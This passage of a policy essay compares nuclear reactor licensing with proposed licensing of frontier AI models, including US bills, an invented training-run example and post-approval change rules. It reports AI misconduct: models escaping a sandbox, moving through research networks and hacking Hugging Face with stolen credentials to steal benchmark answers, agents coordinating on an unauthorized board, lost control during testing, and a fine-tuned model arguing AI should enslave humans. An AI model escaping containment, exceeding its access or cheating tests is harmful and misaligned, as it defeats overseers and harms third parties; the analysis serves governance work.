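
| | Contested hearing | Mandatory hearing before June 2026 | Mandatory hearing under the June policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | An objection from someone with a stake | The application | The application |
| Who presides | Usually a licensing board | A board or the commissioners | A staff facilitator |
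| When | Mostly after the staff's review, until a rule change in late 2026 | After the staff's review | About 30 days after docketing |
| Who takes part | Objectors, company and staff | Company and staff | Anyone, five minutes at a time |
| What it produces | A ruling on each objection | A finding on whether the staff's review was sufficient | A transcript and a summary |

The new meeting is better than the old hearing for someone who lives near a site and wants to be heard. Local people may know things that the company has missed, such as how a road floods in spring, and they can now raise them while the staff still have time to investigate. The meeting is also closer to what the Joint Committee's staff had in mind in 1957. But at 30 days the public can comment only on what the company has written. Nobody outside the NRC yet knows what the staff will conclude about the safety case, and a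 layman reading the application could not have come up with most of the questions the Advisory Committee raised about Kemmerer.

ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026) reports that the policy applied immediately, even to applications already under review. The staff could not hold the meeting 30 days into those reviews. On August 5, 2026, the NRC (2026) announced the first use of the new format, in an advanced reactor's construction permit review.

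### Deadlines for people who do object

The June policy did not change contested hearings, but the NRC had already proposed changes to those in March 2026. According to the proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the agency's model timetable for a contested case would usually exceed the limits in Executive Order 14300 by a significant margin. The timetable was not binding, and some cases ran well past it. The NRC proposed to finish most cases in 8 to 14 months.

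The proposal would achieve this mostly by changing the order of events. The board has generally waited for the staff to finish their review before hearing evidence. It would instead start as soon as practicable after it admits a contention. Objectors would have to put more of their evidence into their first filing. The timetable would allow two full rounds of argument, one on the original objections and another on any that come from new information. After a set date, a new objection would also have to meet the NRC's stricter test for reopening a closed record. A late objection would no longer hold up a license by itself, because the NRC would not treat it as pending until the board had found good cause for the delay.

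This time the agency published an estimate that it would save the government, the industry and the public a combined $51.7 million over five years. That is about $10 million a year across all the NRC's contested cases, which is little compared with the price of one reactor. Companies would gain more from being certain when a case will end.

The NRC announced the final rule on October 30, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), the rule assigns cases to Standard, Focused or Expedited tracks based on the application's complexity. Most cases should take about a year and the simplest about six months. The rule was due to take effect 30 days after its publication in early November and to apply to hearing opportunities that open from then on.

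Holding the hearing alongside the review will save time, and a company benefits from learning early that it has a serious problem. But objectors used to be able to read the finished safety evaluation before the evidence was heard, and base their questions on what the staff had found or missed. Now they may have to argue first and ask for a second round if the evaluation contains something unexpected. At Byron the dispute was about the quality of construction work, which nobody could have assessed a few months into a review. The new system therefore most needs its second round of hearings to work.

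### Congress removes the duty

While the NRC was redesigning the mandatory hearing, members of Congress were trying to abolish it. Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, sponsored H.R. 5549, the Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act, with Schrier and Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat. It moved through the House alongside the bill on the Committee's role. The energy panel approved it unanimously in September, according to Finan (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*. The House passed it in November under a procedure that limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority.

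The bill lets the NRC issue a construction permit, operating license or combined license without a hearing if nobody affected by it asks for one. The NRC must normally give 30 days' notice first. If someone does ask, the agency uses informal procedures rather than trial-like ones. The changes also cover pending applications, as Bureaucracy Times explains. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce stressed that the bill would not affect anyone's right to request a hearing on specific matters. In effect, the bill extends the rule Congress made for operating licenses in 1962 to construction permits.

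The Senate had a companion bill, S. 1757, but senators took a quicker route through a broad bill they were negotiating to speed up federal permits for energy projects and other construction. Section 1501 of the sponsors' text, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), is titled "Updating Hearing Procedures." The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports advanced reactors, identified that section as H.R. 5549 in its November 8 statement, *NIA Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*.

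The Senate passed the permitting bill by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, and the House passed the Senate's text unchanged on December 1, by 249 to 176, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Trump signed it two days later. Unless senators removed section 1501 between November 8 and their vote, his signature ended the compulsory hearing.

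The Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed four nuclear measures as additions to the permitting bill, and the bill to let the Committee decline reviews was not among them. So the Committee's duty to report on every reactor application should still stand.

The new law no longer requires a hearing, so there is probably little reason left to sue over the June policy. Before the change, a challenger could have argued that a meeting where nobody decides anything is not the "hearing" that the Atomic Energy Act required. The NRC answered that the Act does not define the word, set a time for the hearing or prescribe what it must cover. Both positions had some merit.

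The permitting law also makes it harder to challenge a project's environmental review in court. People now have 150 days to sue, down from as many as six years. They must have raised the issue during the public comment period and must allege direct harm. If the court finds a flaw, it can only send the review back to the agency, and the project can go ahead in the meantime. A reactor's neighbors therefore have a strong reason to put their environmental objections in writing early.

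Section 1501 makes the uncontested hearing optional, so the NRC can still hold its new public meetings. In June the commissioners wrote that such meetings would best serve the public interest. They now have to decide whether to keep holding them, given that the staff have 18 months to finish each review.

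## What would a permit to train and a license to deploy decide?

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service, the same day President Trump signed the law that apparently ended the compulsory reactor hearing. The bill would require AI companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. A government that copied both reactor approvals would require a permit to train a model as well as a license to deploy it. The bills now in Congress mostly concern deployment, and approval before training appears mainly in older proposals.

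### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate panel in May 2023 that the government license models above a certain level of ability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing system for advanced models.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, explained that a government could license the computing cluster, the training run, the deployment, or all three. If it licensed all three and OpenAI trained a model in a Microsoft data center, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one to train the model there and another to offer it to customers. The government could instead require only a license before release and refuse it if the company had trained the model carelessly. Smith warned that controlling only deployment would miss dangers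 that arise earlier, such as a foreign government stealing the weights from a poorly protected cluster.

Two advocacy groups turned the idea into detailed plans in 2024. The Center for AI Policy published a draft bill that would have created a federal agency to issue permits, with the strictest rules for the models that used the most compute. Congress never took it up. In *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, proposed requiring companies to get one license to operate a large computing cluster, another to train a powerful model and a third for applications of the trained model. The training license is the closest match to a construction permit, because a regulator could refuse it before any dangerous weights existed.

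California's legislature passed SB 1047 that year, a bill with two steps but no permits. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers would have had to write safety protocols and build in a way to shut the model down before they started training. Before release, they would have had to assess the risks and adopt safeguards, subject to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he was asking for more power than the bill would have given him, including emergency authority to shut AI down. He also wants a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

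### Approval without a licensing law

The Trump administration began controlling some releases in 2026 without waiting for Congress. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, believes government approval of public releases became established practice with that clearance.

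A voluntary review that companies feel unable to refuse works much like a license, except that nobody has published the test a model must pass. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, senators asked for a law to replace this arrangement with a public, technically grounded framework, so that companies and their customers would know the rules.

### The bills as they stand in December 2026

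*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Representative Trahan |
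| Control over release | The company needs approval first | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release | No binding federal standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to an operating license, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

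The SAFE AI Act began as an outline that Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on November 19, 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Jacobs's office, gives its full name as the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or how much goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

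This is as close as any of the three bills comes to a construction permit, because a limit on inputs could stop a company from starting an oversized training run. But according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the bills makes a company justify a particular run in advance. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

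Congresswoman Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It has since been revised, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, the July text required a developer to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks no later than the model's deployment. A company could therefore comply by publishing on the day of release, which would leave outsiders no time to act on the report before the release. The July text licensed the organizations that check the largest developers instead of licensing the models.

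Maloy and Jacobs had also sponsored a narrower bill in the summer, the AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that under the bill, Energy Department laboratories would test large developers' models for nuclear dangers before public release, such as whether a model helps someone obtain a weapon. The article mentions no permit, license or hearing. The bill's clearest link to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is that it counts a model's producing "restricted data", that law's category of nuclear secrets, as an incident. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, described the bill as research that should come before any decision on guardrails.

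Hawley and Blumenthal also moved toward testing first with their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would keep an advanced model off the market until it met the bill's safety criteria, under a program run by the Energy Department, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). It would leave the permanent system for later. MIRI, a research institute that fears superintelligence, explains in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that Congress would receive a detailed recommendation, which could include licensing, within 360 days. The two senators were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

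### A training run in two steps

No country has put a frontier model through both approvals, so an invented example has to show what each could decide. Suppose a developer plans to train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 operations

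That is nearly eight times the threshold in California's SB 53. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $430 million.

The developer applies for a permit with a preliminary report. Before the license decision, it submits a final one.

| | Preliminary report, before training | Final report, before release |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | At most 7.8 × 10^26 operations, on a named cluster | Actual total, including fine-tuning |
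| Abilities | A forecast with a range | Measurements of the finished model |
| Security | Who can reach the weights, and results of trial break-ins at the cluster | Record of intrusions and of who had access |
| Tests | Which tests, how often, and what score counts as dangerous | All results, with reasons for any change to the tests |
| Stopping | Scores or events that require a pause | Every pause, and what the company did |
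| Safeguards | An outline, with the research still to do | Evidence that the safeguards work |
| Monitoring | Plans for watching the model during training | Plans for detecting misuse after release |

One planned test has 200 tasks in which the model helps a novice with dangerous laboratory work. The developer's previous model completed 30 percent. After training much smaller trial models, the developer forecasts that the new model will score between 45 and 65 percent. The regulator and the developer agree that a score above 70 percent would be dangerous enough to require tighter security and stronger safeguards.

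The company will test the model ten times during the run and should pause training while the success rate is still well below 70 percent. The test has only 200 tasks, so a model whose true success rate is 60 percent can easily score seven points higher or lower by chance. The rate might also rise by three points before the next test. Subtracting both margins from 70 gives a stopping point of 60 percent.

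At the eighth test the model scores 61 percent. The company pauses training and resumes six days later, after the regulator confirms that the tighter security is in place. If the chips stand idle, the pause costs about $29 million. A month-long pause would cost $144 million, so the permit would need to require the regulator to decide within days.

After fine-tuning, the finished model scores 74 percent. The forecast was wrong because it covered only pre-training, and models now gain much of their ability afterward. In its final report, the company has to show that its safeguards prevent misuse. It can't argue that the model is harmless, as it might have hoped to when it applied for the permit.

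Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get dangerous help from a model despite its safeguards, and fail every time. A common rule of thumb in statistics divides three by the number of attempts, so the testers can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about one in 1,000. If 10,000 people each make one serious attempt after release, up to about ten might still succeed. The number could be higher if criminals are better at this than the testers.

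The regulator might license the model for use through the company's own computers, where the company can run the filters and watch for misuse. It might refuse permission to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

### What could a regulator know before training?

A regulator could make several firm findings at the permit stage. Inspectors can count chips and compare the electricity bill with the compute the company declares. A company that wanted to secretly double the compute in its run would need twice the chips or another 90 days. Security experts can try to break into the cluster. The regulator can also check that the tests exist, that the company has people able to run them, and that someone independent of the release schedule can order a pause.

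The regulator could require that the danger threshold be set before training. The Committee has complained that some recent reactor applicants designed the plant first and then fitted the safety criteria to it. That complaint applies more strongly to a developer that has already spent $430 million when it learns its model's score.

The rest of the construction permit test fits AI poorly. The NRC approved Kemmerer partly on a forecast that TerraPower's research would settle the open safety questions in time. Engineers can test sodium, salt and steel in a laboratory years before they build the heat exchanger, but nobody can test a safeguard on a model that does not exist, although trials on earlier models give some guidance. Ninety days is also a short time for research. Before training, the regulator could not honestly find that the finished model will stay below the danger line, that its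 safeguards will hold, or that it will behave in use as it does in tests. Even after training, it is hard to establish that test behavior will match behavior in use, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

A permit to train should therefore decide less than a construction permit does. It can settle whether the company can train the model securely, notice problems and stop. The regulator has to wait until the licensing stage to decide whether the model is safe enough to use.

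### Where internal deployment falls

Unlike a reactor, which can't produce power for its owner before it has an operating license, an AI model can do useful work before its training is over, and its developer has a strong incentive to use it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview this way, and a license covering only public release would not have applied to that use.

A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 asking for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally." The letter cited incidents that summer in which models had escaped human oversight. The SAFE draft takes the same position and would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well as release. The weaker July FRONTIER Act required the largest developers to report catastrophic risks from internal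 use and let the Commerce Secretary suspend that use if disaster seemed imminent.

If a company needed a license for all internal use of a model, it could never get one, because it has to run the model to produce the test results that the license requires. Low-power testing solves the same problem for reactors. An AI regulator could let the training permit cover tests by a small team on computers cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. The company would then need a second approval before its staff could use the model for ordinary work, and a third before the public could use it.

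The boundary between the first two stages matters most, because a company could easily stretch the word "testing" to cover actual use. The permit should therefore define the stages by what the model can reach and how many copies are running. A model that can edit the company's research code is in use, even if the company calls that testing. Isolated testing needs conditions too. Jacobs defended the SAFE AI Act partly by pointing out that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other firms' systems, so some of the harm she had in mind came before any release.

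### A decision based on forecasts

Critics can argue that a training permit would rest on guesswork. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute and accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would guess the next piece of text in a sample. But it reported in 2023 that some specific skills were still hard to predict. Smith made the broader point that developers keep finding new abilities and safety problems even after release.

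Uncertainty in the forecast has a limited effect on a permit that sets only security, testing and stopping conditions, because a bad forecast leads to an earlier pause than expected. In the invented run, the forecast was wrong by nine points and the company still stopped in time. The permit would fail if the tests missed the dangerous ability altogether.

That is a bigger problem, and it affects the license too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depended on methods that do not yet exist. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* similarly argues that safety tests can't yet show when a model has been tested enough. It proposes licensing private testers to build an industry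 that develops the science. *Check Before Launch*, which makes the centrist think tank Third Way's case for mandatory vetting, considers giving the decision to CAISI or to such private organizations.

Weak tests are a good reason to doubt a license that certifies a model as safe, but the company relies on the same tests, so they are a poorer reason to let it decide alone. The AEC licensed reactors for years using doubtful computer codes for emergency cooling, and it had to defend those codes at the 1972 hearing. A regulator could grant narrower licenses where the tests are weakest, limiting who may use a model until there is more evidence. The government's first limits on GPT-5.6 took roughly this form.

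### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

A small company would pay as much for an application as a large one. If preparing both reports cost $10 million, that would add about 2 percent to the price of the $430 million run but 50 percent to the price of a $20 million run. Large companies could then support licensing because it keeps smaller ones out. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) stated that new requirements should not bar new entrants, and *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) said that regulation should not "lock in monopolies."

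The usual reply is to set a threshold that exempts smaller developers. Under the July FRONTIER Act, only about five companies would have had to hire licensed verifiers, while other frontier developers would have had lighter duties. The ATOMIC Act would apply to companies that have spent $2 billion on AI in the previous five years or used a very large amount of compute. With thresholds like these, a start-up with a $20 million training run would not need a permit.

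A threshold on compute or spending works as long as small companies train weak models. Caprio told the Deseret News that the Chinese company DeepSeek had asked American chatbots millions of questions and recorded their answers. Training on such answers can produce a strong model at much lower cost. The threshold would therefore miss some dangerous models, and lowering it would bring back the licensing burden on small firms.

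If CAISI let each company improve its models only by a fixed proportion, the leader would stay in front indefinitely, while the same ceiling for every company would let the others catch up.

Large companies can also try to shape the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was, and appeared to put the company's business interests ahead of safety. So large companies may prefer a light federal law that heads off a stricter one to heavy licensing that shuts out rivals.

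### Delay and foreign rivals

The NRC took about 21 months to approve Kemmerer's construction permit, while the hypothetical training run lasts three months. If reviews were as slow as the NRC's, an American company would release a model years after designing it, while competitors abroad kept working. Schiff, who wants binding rules, also wrote that the United States "cannot afford to cede ground to China."

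Most of an AI review could overlap with work the company has to do anyway. The regulator could read the preliminary report while engineers set up the cluster, and follow the tests during the run. Only the last stage has to come after training. If that stage took 30 days and the pause took six, the review would delay the company by 36 days. This assumes that the regulator has enough skilled staff, but Smith warned in 2024 that the federal government lacked expertise in machine learning. Without enough skilled staff, the regulator would either keep the company waiting or approve a model it had not properly examined.

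A license to deploy could cover foreign models too, because Congress can regulate what companies sell to Americans, but an American permit to train would not apply to training runs in other countries. Requiring the permit would therefore put American developers at a disadvantage unless other governments adopted something similar. This is a serious objection to a permit that forbids training or slows it greatly. It has less force against one that mainly requires good security, since a company that lets a rival steal its weights loses its lead anyway. The senators' letter about model access also argues that clear standards would preserve the incentive to build and buy trusted American models.

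### Legal limits

Reactor licensing raised no free-speech problem, because a reactor makes electricity. A model produces text and code, and its weights are information that the developer may want to publish. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require official permission before someone can publish.

In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California held that the government's licensing rule for exporting encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rule before the court could decide again. In 2001 an appeals court in New York accepted that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. Neither case involved anything like a frontier model.

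The Atomic Energy Act provides a closer precedent. In March 1979 the government used the Act's rules on restricted data to get a federal court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case that September after others published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on whether those rules could lawfully stop a magazine from publishing.

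On these precedents, a permit to train looks the easiest to defend, because the government would be regulating the operation of a very large industrial facility. A license to publish weights would be the hardest to defend, but it is also where approval in advance matters most, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A licensing law could reduce the legal risk by following *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship. The Court required censors to decide quickly, to go to a judge if they wanted to ban a film, and to carry the burden of proof. Reactor licensing puts that burden on the company.

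Administrative law also limits regulators, who can refuse a license only under powers that Congress has given them. The June export controls on Anthropic's models raised this problem immediately. According to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Congressman Sam Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans asked the Commerce Department what legal authority it had used, and how and by what criteria it had evaluated the models.

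In 1954 Congress could tell the AEC to ensure "adequate protection" and let the agency decide what that meant. Courts then often deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. The Court also expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims power over questions of great economic importance. An AI statute should therefore say explicitly that the regulator may judge how much risk is acceptable, and list the kinds of harm it may consider. The regulator would also have to give reasons that hold up on appeal, which is difficult when experts disagree about what a test score means.

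A developer with a federal license might still face a state regulator. Congress gave the federal government sole authority over reactor safety, but none of the three AI bills would override stronger state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of the best federal framework yet, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws. The current bills avoid that problem, but a company could win federal approval and then receive a shutdown order from California if Newsom gets the power he wants.

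## Where does licensing a fixed object fail for AI models?

A federal and a state regulator reviewing an AI model would first have to agree on which model they meant. The NRC rarely has this problem. TerraPower's operating license, if the company gets one, will cover one reactor at one site in Wyoming, built to a design that the final safety analysis report describes in detail. Building a second copy would take years and billions of dollars, and would require another license. A running reactor changes slowly, partly because many changes have to wait for a shutdown. Operators also load the first fuel on a known date, and until then the plant can release almost no radioactive material.

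A developer can change an approved AI model in an afternoon, and copying one costs almost nothing. A model may also be harmful before its developer releases it.

### Changes after approval

A model's capabilities depend on more than its weights. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that they also depend on the software developers build around the model and how much computing power it gets when it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a question before replying and does better on many tasks when it has more time. A company can make such a model more capable by changing a setting, without changing the weights an inspector examined.

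Tools can matter even more. A model that only returns text can explain how to break into a server, but the same model with a web browser and a way to run programs can try to break in.

Customers change models too, because many developers let them fine-tune a model on their own examples. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. On questions the researchers had picked to show the effect, it gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate on ordinary questions would be lower. A customer could cause a change like this without intending it, and the developer's tests of the original model would not reveal it.

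### Copies

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can send it anywhere in a little over two hours.

People who download published weights can fine-tune away the safeguards. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model for biology and hacking, as an attacker might. They concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. This is a much better test than trying the model with its safeguards on, but it can't account for better fine-tuning methods invented later, when nobody can withdraw the model.

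A thief can also spread a model that its developer never meant to publish, so Smith wanted security rules to start with the computing cluster. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a foreign government that steals an important training method could build its own powerful model without the weights. Rules about how a company handles its models would not cover that theft.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can be done without breaking into the developer's systems. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also published six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's answers. In that case DeepSeek was distilling its own model, not the American chatbots in Caprio's complaint. A distilled model has different weights from the original, so a regulator comparing the two files would find no match.

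### Thresholds that training outgrows

Most proposals use training compute to decide which models need a license. This works only if dangerous models keep needing large amounts of compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite two small models that probably fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many far larger models at coding and mathematics in 2024, and o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects within a few months of o1's release.

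The compute needed to reach a given ability also falls as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had been halving about every eight months for language models. The hypothetical training run in the licensing example used 7.8 × 10^26 operations. At that rate, an equally capable model would need about 9.8 × 10^25 two years later, just under the California threshold. Its developer would need no permit, even though the regulator had once considered a model with the same abilities dangerous enough to examine.

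The threshold also comes to cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. Companies well behind the frontier start to cross it, and a regulator with few experts has to spend time on models that are no longer unusual. California's SB 1047 dealt with this by adding a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million.

Training compute is also hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed run that it restarted, or the compute it used to produce artificial training data. They also ask whether all use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning from it. Lawmakers can answer these questions, but states may answer them differently, and developers have an incentive to choose whichever method keeps them under the threshold. By mid-2025, observers thought that 10 to 20 percent of training compute was going into the later stages of training,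 up from about 1 percent, so an early definition that ignored those stages would now leave out a sizeable part of the total.

### Harm before release

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test in 1986. By then it had been running for more than two years and was full of fission products. The July 2026 accident at OpenAI, by contrast, involved a prototype that the company had not released.

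OpenAI (2026) tested how well its models could hack, using exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. It ran them without the filters it uses for customers, to find out the most they could do, and had also reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. The models worked in an isolated environment with no direct internet access and could install software only through an intermediary server.

They found an unknown flaw in that server, used it to break out, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They worked out that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold the answers to the exercises, so they got into its systems with stolen credentials and other unknown flaws and took the solutions from its main database. OpenAI also found that they had used accounts on four other services. METR's *Brief independent investigation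 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the AI agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board.

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was a stronger research prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release and afterward deactivated and encrypted. A law that required approval only before release would never have applied to the prototype.

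OpenAI also had some warning. It admitted in a technical report that it had missed several earlier signs of its models exploiting flaws and escaping from test environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). California sued the company on November 16. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give details (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faced it (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

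The number 80 comes from one side of a lawsuit, and without the details outsiders can't tell how many of those cases were serious. But OpenAI's defense is an argument for regulating tests at every large developer. A training permit could cover those tests because it would already be in force when they began.

### How nuclear law handles change

Reactors change too, and the NRC does not review every new pump. Section 50.59 of its regulations lets a company with an operating license alter its plant or procedures, or run a test that the safety report doesn't describe, without asking first. The company has to ask if the change would alter the technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria. Under the July 2026 text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, it needs a license amendment if the change would:

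1. make an accident that the safety report covers more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover;
6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover;
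7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in fission products, such as the metal around the fuel;
8. depart from the methods of analysis on which the safety case rests.

The company makes this decision itself. It must write down its reasons, keep the records, and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years. NRC inspectors check a sample.

The words "more than minimally" date from 1999. Under the earlier rule, described in the notice proposing the change (Federal Register 1998), a company needed approval for any "unreviewed safety question." That covered changes that might increase a risk, so on a strict reading even a trivial increase required an amendment.

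An amendment is a small licensing case in which the company applies, the NRC publishes a notice and offers a hearing, and the staff write a safety evaluation explaining why they approved or refused the request. The NRC's *New Procedures for Providing Public Notice Concerning Issuance of Amendments* (1983) set out criteria for sorting these requests. If an amendment involves no significant hazard, the NRC can issue it before holding any requested hearing.

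This system works because everyone can compare a change with the detailed description in the final safety analysis report. An AI regulator would need an equivalent document listing the model's measured abilities, tools, safeguards and permitted users, and how the developer tested it. The eighth criterion would be particularly useful because it would stop a developer from switching to an easier test when a new version did badly on the old one.

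### When the company misjudges the change

Southern California Edison relied on this rule when it replaced the steam generators at its two San Onofre reactors in 2010 and 2011. A steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes that carry hot, radioactive water from the reactor, which boils the clean water around them. The company concluded that it needed license amendments only for a few related items, such as the rules for inspecting the tubes. NRC inspectors reviewed its evaluation and found nothing wrong.

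On January 31, 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked. The company estimated the radiation dose to the public at a tiny fraction of the legal limit, but inspections showed that more than 100 tubes had worn against each other in less than a year. A design error had made conditions inside the generators harsher than expected. The company never restarted either reactor, and in June 2013 it announced that it would close both.

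People at the NRC disagreed about whether the rule had failed. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the agency's inspector general that the company should have applied for an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) defended the rule on behalf of the NRC's staff in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, arguing that it sorts changes into those that need approval and those that don't, and was never meant to check whether a design is sound. Nobody had noticed the error, so the company could not have considered it when it applied the criteria.

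Dapas and colleagues are right about the rule's purpose, but their point concedes the main problem, which is that a company answers the eight questions with its own analysis, so if the analysis is wrong, the answers will be wrong too. With an amendment, the NRC's specialists would at least have reviewed the design before installation. Hindsight may be part of why the former official is confident they would have rejected it.

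An AI developer that applied such criteria to its own updates would face a worse version of the same problem, because engineers understand water and steel far better than anyone understands what extra training does to a model.

In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting companies use numerical risk estimates to show that any increase in risk is minimal, and letting them change their methods of analysis without prior review if they have an acceptable program for validating them, according to Nuclear News. The agency had not adopted the proposal by late October, when it finalized its first major reactor rule under the executive order, on a different subject, according to gHale. AI developers have nothing comparable to the decades of equipment failure records that reactor operators can use in risk estimates, so an AI regulator should not copy this part of the proposal.

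### One model through five changes

We can use the invented model from the licensing example to compare how different rules would work after approval. Without safeguards, the model completed 74 percent of 200 dangerous laboratory tasks. The regulator licensed it for use through the company's own computers but refused permission to publish the weights. Over the next year, the company updates the model, gives it tools, lets a customer fine-tune it and asks again to publish the weights. A foreign firm also distills it.

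Three kinds of rule could apply. A fixed-object license covers one set of weights. A rule modeled on section 50.59 lets the developer make changes that don't raise the risk appreciably. A license on the developer covers everything it does with its models, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

| Event | Fixed-object license | 50.59-style rule | License on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | A new license, because the weights are new | The company tests the update and applies only if the risk has grown | A report at regular intervals, or at once for a major gain |
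| New tools | Nothing, because the weights are the same | An application, because a new type of accident is possible | Notice of a major decision, with a risk assessment |
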